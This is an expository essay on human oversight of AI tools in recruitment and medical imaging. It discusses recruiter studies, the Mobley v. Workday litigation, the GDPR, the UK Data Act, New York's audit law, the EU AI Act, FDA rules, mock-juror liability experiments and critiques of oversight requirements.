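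Some participants had also delegated decisions more obviously, by letting AI screen out applicants. One used an AI agent and said she could "almost blindly" send the 15% it approved to an interview. She still felt in control because she gave the agent its instructions and was responsible for the result. Another trusted her AI filter enough not to double-check whom it had removed. But a recruiter can be responsible for a decision without having checked it, and neither of these two could know whether the AI had rejected someone suitable.

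The interviews show how these recruiters described their work, but cannot show how much the AI changed their decisions. The researchers did not compare the summaries with the transcripts, or the AI's rejections with a person's. A recruiter who relies on an accurate summary may lose nothing. Some participants were also well aware of the AI's influence, and one said that people were bound to rely on it for information. The researchers approached 560 people on LinkedIn who reported using generative AI, and interviewed only 19 of them, plus three they found through acquaintances and referrals. The study can therefore identify ways recruiters lose control without noticing, but cannot establish how common those ways are.

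Surati and colleagues also report that recruiters were losing skills. One junior recruiter worried that she might not be able to do her job without ChatGPT. But they did not test anyone's skills, and a few participants said that AI had taught them new ones, such as using Excel formulas. Their evidence for deskilling is much weaker than that of the Polish colonoscopy study, which at least measured performance.

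### Searching instead of approving

Jobindex's arrangement makes oversight easier than one-click approval does, partly because the AI suggests candidates but removes nobody, so a recruiter can still find a good candidate it missed. When an AI filter rejects applicants before a person reads their files, a recruiter would have to search the rejected applications to find such a candidate, and the recruiter who trusted her filter saw no need to.

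The Danish recruiters also have to search for candidates themselves, which gives them grounds for disagreeing with the AI. *From Queries to Candidates* (2025), an analysis of nearly 18,000 search tasks at a large Scandinavian job portal, found that recruiters usually try several queries, in sessions that can last for hours. By the end, a recruiter has seen many candidates whom she can compare with the AI's. Someone who sees only a recommendation and a button to approve it has nothing to compare it with unless she chooses to look for alternatives.

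Recruiters can also easily disagree with a recommendation, since they can leave a candidate uncontacted without giving a reason or asking a superior. They can skip the whole list if they find it useless, and they skipped it for more than a third of jobs. This freedom also allows under-reliance. Some of the skipped lists probably contained good candidates whom the recruiter never found, but the logs cannot show how many.

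Management can pressure staff to rely on AI advice even when it is optional. Several people in Surati's study said that their companies expected them to use AI, and one company had made AI use a goal for every department. If Jobindex began to judge recruiters by how many jobs they completed in a day, they would have good reason to fill their shortlists from the top of the AI's list, although the software would still let them search. Searching is also the time-consuming part of the work, so an employer that buys an AI to save time will be tempted to cut it, and would then lose much of the oversight.

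A person's independent judgement can also be biased. Some of Surati's participants no longer trusted résumés because so many applicants used AI to write them, so they relied more on gut instinct and cultural fit. Surati and colleagues warn that this may bring back biases that recruiters hoped AI would remove. At Jobindex, recruiters searched without seeing names or photos and still contacted women at a lower rate than men.

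Fabris (2025) draws on an experiment and interviews with recruiters to argue that the fairness of a ranked list depends on the task, the interface and the recruiter's strategy as well as on the algorithm. Jobindex shows recruiters the AI's list before they do their own search, which works against independent judgment. Wilson and colleagues found that biased recommendations could sway even people who thought the recommendations were poor, so a recruiter who has looked through the list may search for more people like those on it. Jobindex could test this by showing the list first for a random selection of jobs and only after the recruiter's own search for the others. Searches done before seeing the list would also record whom each recruiter would have chosen without the AI. The present logs lack this information for any job where the recruiter checked the list.

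## What the law counts as a human decision

Recruiters at Jobindex can skip the AI's list, so it would be hard to argue that the software decides whom they contact. In the American lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, the two sides disagree about how much the software decides. Workday sells a platform through which employers receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in February 2023, alleging that its AI had repeatedly screened him out of jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday responds that employers make the decisions. No court has yet ruled on this dispute or on whether the software discriminates.

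### A rejection at 1:50 a.m.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017, without success. He is a Black man over 40 with a finance degree, experience in IT support and customer service, and a history of anxiety and depression. One job at Hewlett Packard allegedly required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. In Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, he describes a similar email that made him wonder who could be reading applications at that hour.

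The timing suggests that no person read the application, but it doesn't show that AI rejected it. An employer can set an online form to reject anyone who lacks a required licence, for example, even at night. The difference between an employer's own rule and a vendor's AI matters a great deal in law.

Mobley relies on the disparate impact doctrine, under which a hiring practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. He has to identify the practice, show the disadvantage and show that the practice caused it. The federal laws he invokes apply to employers, their agents and employment agencies. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor and did not fall into any of these categories.

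In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are traditionally an employer's job. If employers handed that job to Workday, she reasoned, Workday can be liable for how it does it, whether it uses people or software. She said a spreadsheet maker would not be an agent if an employer used its program to sort applicants by birth date and discard everyone over 40, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

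Lin also gave Workday's lawyers a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, and employers use it without knowing what it does. The employers would not have discriminated intentionally, so if the vendor could not be an agent, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

The judge rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination for lack of supporting facts. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and asks only whether it plausibly describes a breach of the law. Her conclusion that Workday was an agent therefore holds only if Mobley can prove what he alleges.

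### Taking part in a decision

Workday's next defence was that it does not recommend candidates. One of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advert and shows the employer a result such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday said that this result was not a recommendation and that its software could not reject anyone without the employer's participation.

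Judge Lin was unconvinced, and wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that software can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically. She added that an applicant with a "low" score could count as having been denied a recommendation. She allowed people aged 40 or over who had applied since September 2020 to join the age claim if Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them. To qualify, their result must also have reached the employer, unless the software had rejected them automatically.

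The weight each employer gave the scores did not matter for this purpose. Lin reasoned that a biased score would make older applicants compete on unequal terms, whatever a recruiter did with it afterwards. So a recruiter's power to override the software does not by itself remove its vendor from the case. The recruiter's behaviour still matters to the outcome, because a score that every recruiter ignored could not have kept anyone from getting a job. Lin left Workday free to argue later that any disadvantage came from employers' preferences.

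HR Dive reports that in March 2026 Lin held that the federal age law protects job applicants as well as employees. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claim, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

Her ruling of 22 June 2026 concerned California's discrimination law. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she allowed these claims to go ahead for applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. She also held that Workday could be directly liable for its own part in a decision, without any finding against the employer. She let one applicant's disability claim proceed, but dismissed a new claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory about how Workday hires its own staff.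 Lawyers at the same firm, Duane Morris, note in *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that this was not a ruling on the merits.

Workday told HR Dive that the claims were false, that customers kept "full control of their hiring processes" and that it designed its tools with human oversight "at their core". But Mobley's lawyers can quote Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward in the recruiting process."

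### The position in November 2026

In September 2026, the applicants asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*. Their proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability. They argue that Workday used the same screening technology for all its customers, so a court can decide for everyone at once whether it discriminates.

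Workday opposed the request on 10 November. It also asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company's filings, in which it calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that each customer turns on and configures the tools, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

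Workday argues that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed tool and from nearly 500 that had not. If the AI had caused the rejections, one would expect a difference. But these reports come from people who joined a lawsuit because employers kept rejecting them, so they would describe rejection almost everywhere, with or without AI. A proper test would be whether, among all applicants, the gap in outcomes between older and younger ones was wider where the tools were on. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday also says that the applicants' expert could not analyse age because the data handed over do not include it.

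Employers' records of what recruiters did with each score would also help. Workday's account would look much stronger if recruiters often interviewed people with low scores and rejected people with high ones. The applicants' account would look much stronger if recruiters nearly always followed the scores, although a recruiter may agree with a score for her own good reasons.

The government's position has changed during the case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, had backed Mobley. In 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. Private plaintiffs can still use it, which makes lawsuits like this one more important.

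### Two hundred rejections in ten minutes

Suppose an employer's software marks 200 applicants as unsuitable, and a recruiter approves all 200 rejections in ten minutes, or three seconds each. On Lin's reading of American discrimination law, it hardly matters whether these were human decisions, because the employer is responsible for its selections either way, and the vendor may be too if its score contributed to them. Under European data protection law, whether they count as human decisions does matter, and it depends on the recruiter.

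Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the applicant explicitly consents. An employer that relies on contract or consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

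A single click does not take a decision outside Article 22. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The recruiter may have the authority, but nobody can consider the relevant data about an applicant in three seconds. Unless she did more work beforehand, her 200 approvals probably count as automated decisions.

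The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores and sells them to banks. After a bank refused a person a loan, that person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA declined to reveal its weighting, citing trade secrecy, and argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the bank does not know how the score works and SCHUFA, which does, would have no duty to explain it.

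This is close to Lin's worry about a vendor and an employer who can each blame the other. Applied to recruitment, the judgment could make the company that sells the scores answerable under Article 22, even though a recruiter formally rejects each applicant. But it was about credit, and courts still have to work out how it applies to hiring.

They will also have to decide what it means to draw strongly on a score. In SCHUFA's case, the German court had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The recruiter followed the software in all 200 cases, which looks like at least as strong a link, but her agreement alone would not show that she had depended on the score. If the job was for a nurse and none of the 200 had a nursing licence, a careful recruiter working without software would have rejected them all too.

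### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has now rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling (using software to evaluate people from their personal data). The Act does not set a minimum time or list what a reviewer must read, but ministers can define the term more closely by regulation.

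The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, is more specific in its guidance on AI, most of which predates the Act. It says reviewers should weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available information and take other factors into account. If they routinely agree with the software and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. In the example, the employer's log shows a decision every three seconds, so the employer would need other evidence that the recruiter had assessed the applicants.

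British law defines human involvement more explicitly than EU law, but failing this test has less serious consequences for a British employer than for one in the EU. The British Act generally permits solely automated decisions, with stricter rules when they use sensitive data such as health records. The employer must tell applicants about the decision and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

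Reviewing only the rejections that applicants contest might be a sensible use of a recruiter's time. If she spent two minutes on each of 200 applications, she would need six hours and 40 minutes. If ten applicants contested their rejections, she could spend 20 minutes on each and finish in half that time. She would also have information the software lacked, because the applicants would have told her what they thought it had got wrong.

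But people can contest a decision only if they know about it. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that experts think there have been few lawsuits over hiring software partly because many applicants do not know that employers use it. The applicants who do contest decisions may also be the most confident ones, not necessarily those the software treated worst.

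### The way out of New York's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have certain hiring tools independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the tool selects or favours people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The required audit does not cover age or disability, so it would not have tested two of Mobley's three original claims.

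The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". City officials defined this narrowly, so the law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment. The law does not cover an employer that treats the score as one of several criteria and gives it no more weight than any of the others. It also does not cover an employer whose recruiters are free to disregard the score, provided they do not in practice give it the most weight.

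The recruiter with 200 rejections should fall within the definition, since she can hardly have used anything except the score. But the employer initially decides whether its tool is covered, and it can describe her role as discretionary. It does not have to publish that assessment, so an outsider who finds no audit on the company's website cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, considers its tool exempt, or uses no such tool.

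Wright and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Null Compliance*. Their 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but they deter little if nobody looks for violations.

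The experiments with biased recommendations suggest that recruiters often cannot detect the bias. This weakens the case for exempting tools with a human in the loop, because a nominal reviewer may remove the requirement for an audit that could have found bias she cannot see.

### Duties to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act generally classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as "high-risk" and makes human oversight one of the conditions for using it. The Act exempts systems that perform minor tasks, such as preparatory work that does not materially influence a decision, but it does not exempt systems that profile people. An employer therefore cannot avoid these duties by having a recruiter approve the scores.

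Article 14 requires the software's maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These requirements overlap with most of the conditions for real oversight set out at the beginning, but the Act does not expressly require that overseers have independent information about the applicant or a personal reason to check.

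In the example, the recruiter's ten minutes would not automatically put her employer in breach. A regulator would have to ask whether she had been trained, whether she could reject a recommendation without trouble, and whether her workload left time to do so. Her employer would struggle to claim that it had given her the necessary support if it expected her to clear 200 applications in ten minutes. It would have a better defence if it had allowed her a whole day and she had chosen to finish in ten minutes.

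The Act does not set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. In a hiring experiment, warnings led participants to check more, but they did not make significantly better choices.

In 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties for recruitment software will now apply from 2 December 2027, more than a year later than originally planned. Until then, the recruiter's approvals in an EU country fall mainly under the GDPR and ordinary discrimination law. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028. The 2024 Act placed much medical imaging software in this category.

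### Software that analyses medical images

In the United States, the FDA also has to decide when a doctor's judgment makes it unnecessary to regulate software. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises doctors. To qualify, the software must let doctors independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. For example, a program that matches a patient's records to a published treatment guideline and shows the doctor both might not count as a medical device.

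The exemption does not cover software that analyses a medical image. Such software remains a medical device however carefully a radiologist checks its output, and the FDA kept this rule when it revised its guidance in January 2026. The rule makes practical sense because a doctor can read a guideline and see whether it fits her patient, but she cannot inspect the calculation that turned millions of pixels into a score. She can only look at the image again and form her own opinion.

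Under the FDA's rules, software that marks suspicious areas on a scan is "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist", and its maker has to provide evidence that people read scans better with it. Software that only moves urgent scans up the queue may not mark a location on a scan or remove a scan from the queue, and the usual reading remains the default for every patient.

The FDA thus regulates the product on the assumption that a radiologist will read the image properly, but it does not regulate the practice of medicine, including how long she looks or how often she overrides the software. A maker can show in a reader study that radiologists do better with its product, and a hospital can then have its radiologists use that product under a much heavier workload. The ImageChecker's history shows that good results in early studies do not guarantee a benefit in ordinary practice.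 If a radiologist's reading goes wrong, malpractice law applies, and a jury may have to judge her disagreement with the software.

### What mock jurors thought of radiologists who disagreed with AI

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested how jurors might react. They asked 1,334 American adults to read about a patient who was suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some participants read that the radiologist had used no AI. Others read that an AI had also missed the abnormality, or that the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

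| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants were considerably more likely to blame the radiologist when an AI had found the abnormality. When the AI had missed it, they blamed her little or no less than when there was no AI. Blame tended to fall when participants also learned the AI's error rate. This makes sense, because if half of an AI's flags are false alarms, a radiologist who dismissed one was not necessarily careless.

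These participants read a short summary and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Many malpractice claims also never reach a jury. Every radiologist in the study had made a mistake. In practice, a radiologist who correctly dismisses an AI's flag is unlikely to be sued over it, so jurors rarely see the benefits of such overrides.

Other research shows that an AI's advice can also protect a doctor. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked mock jurors about doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice on treatment. The jurors judged doctors who accepted advice to give standard care as more reasonable than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice did not gain a similar advantage.

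### What liability does to overrides

A simple calculation shows how the fear of a lawsuit could change a radiologist's decisions. Let p be the chance that a flagged spot is cancer, L the expected legal cost to her if she dismisses a cancer, and C the cost she attaches to an unnecessary follow-up scan. If she thought only about these costs, she would order the scan when

p × L > C(1 − p),

which for small p means roughly when p is above C/L. Suppose this threshold is 2% without AI. If L rises in proportion to the share of mock jurors who side against her over a missed lung cancer, from 65.2% to 78.7%, the threshold falls to about 1.7%. She would now order a scan for a patient with a 1.8% chance of cancer, whom she would otherwise have reassured. A good AI's flag is a medical reason to raise her estimate of p, but this lower threshold is a legal effect on top of that. It would be the same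 if the flag told her nothing about the patient.

The true effect may be larger, because a record of the AI's flag could also make patients more likely to sue, or smaller, because most radiologists care about much more than lawsuits. Either way, liability should discourage radiologists from dismissing the AI's flags, since dismissing a correct one is legally dangerous. It should do little to discourage them from investigating a spot the AI did not flag, because doing so adds hardly any legal risk, although it costs money and may worry the patient.

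That could help some patients. The arbitration panels in the British AIMS study might have accepted a few more of the AI's correct flags if they had been slightly more afraid of dismissing a cancer. But most of their overrides spared healthy women a recall, and a rule that punished only wrong overrides would make panels less willing to overrule the AI when it flags a healthy woman.

Recruiters face a different kind of pressure. Lin noted in 2024 that the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states has held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under two of the laws Mobley relies on. The employer is liable, so how the law affects a recruiter depends on her employer's instructions. A cautious employer might tell her to follow a score it has tested for bias, because a rejected applicant can more easily challenge an unexplained exception. Another might tell her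 to record a reason for every rejection, so that the employer can deny that it left the decision to software.

Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. This removes one reason to blame the software but does not specify how closely an employer's recruiters should check it.

If the applicants in *Mobley* win, vendors will have a stronger reason to test their tools for bias. They will also have a reason to present those tools as more like Lin's spreadsheet, by having employers choose the criteria and by calling the output information instead of a recommendation. This could give recruiters more real control, or it could only relabel the output.

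### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies the regulation of algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can do more harm than good. He reviewed 41 policies from around the world for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some prohibited or restricted decisions made solely by software, some required officials to keep the final say, and some required officials' involvement to be meaningful.

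He argues that all these policies depend on people noticing and correcting an algorithm's errors, which research shows they mostly cannot do reliably. Governments nevertheless cite human oversight as a reason to accept flawed or controversial algorithms. He concludes that requiring oversight makes it easier to adopt an algorithm without fixing its faults, and lets both the agency and the vendor shift responsibility to the person overseeing it.

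Green proposes requiring the agency to justify the algorithm before using it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan. An employer that followed the same principle could not rely on the recruiter's 200 clicks and would first have to test whether recruiters working at that speed corrected the software's mistakes.

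The evidence on breast screening supports part of Green's argument but complicates another part. Reviewers often dismissed correct flags, but the German safety net also led radiologists to cancers they had first passed over. A policy that gave up on human involvement would lose this benefit. Green's proposal can accommodate this point, since the German programme produced the kind of evidence he asks for. But the programme could produce that evidence only by using the AI on hundreds of thousands of women, so a strict requirement for proof in advance could prevent anyone from gathering it. Trials with limited approval would be a reasonable compromise.

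A second reply is that Green demands too much of the human if he expects her only to correct errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price list other purposes for human involvement, such as explaining a decision, treating the person affected with dignity, or slowing the process down. They argue that lawmakers should state which purpose they intend and design the whole system around it. A recruiter who listens to a rejected applicant may do something valuable even if she rarely changes the result. But approving a recommendation in three seconds serves none of these purposes, and an employer should not be able to defend it by citing the value of a hearing that the applicant never received.

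What replaces the flawed algorithm also matters. If an employer abandons its software because nobody can oversee it properly, recruiters will decide alone, with their own biases and mistakes. Green has good reason to say that weak oversight does not make a bad tool acceptable, but finding out whether the tool is worse than recruiters deciding alone requires testing both.

### Elish's crumple zone

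The anthropologist M. C. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for an accident despite having had little control over what the system did. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious errors, and much of the public discussion focused on these. Elish points out that automation had shaped their situation, since pilots who seldom fly by hand get little practice at doing so.

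A radiologist could be in a similar position, because she signs the report but her hospital chooses the software, the threshold at which it flags a scan and the number of scans she must read in a day. Bernstein's mock jurors blamed a radiologist more when the AI had found what she missed, and only some of them learned how often the AI was wrong. A recruiter who must approve 200 rejections in a morning might likewise appear in the records as having made 200 decisions.

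Workday's defence, that the decisions belong to the people who use its product, looks like a corporate version of the same argument. But employers have some control over the tools, because they choose whether to switch them on and can ask for test results before they buy. Elish's argument therefore fits the recruiter better than it fits the company that employs her.

The best reply to Elish is that some overseers are in control. A radiologist who has enough time, sees the whole image and dismisses an obvious tumour has made her own mistake, and freeing her from blame would remove one reason to look carefully. Others can also be liable even when the operator is blamed. Hospitals often pay for their employees' negligence. Under an EU directive that applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, so an injured patient can claim compensation for a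 defect without proving that the maker was negligent.

When liability is shared, courts still have to work out how much control each party had, and for that they need to know more than who approved the recommendation. A detailed log would help them tell a careless reviewer from one who had no real chance to review the case. It would show what the software displayed, when the radiologist or recruiter saw it, how many other cases she had to finish that day, and what happened to colleagues who disagreed with the software.
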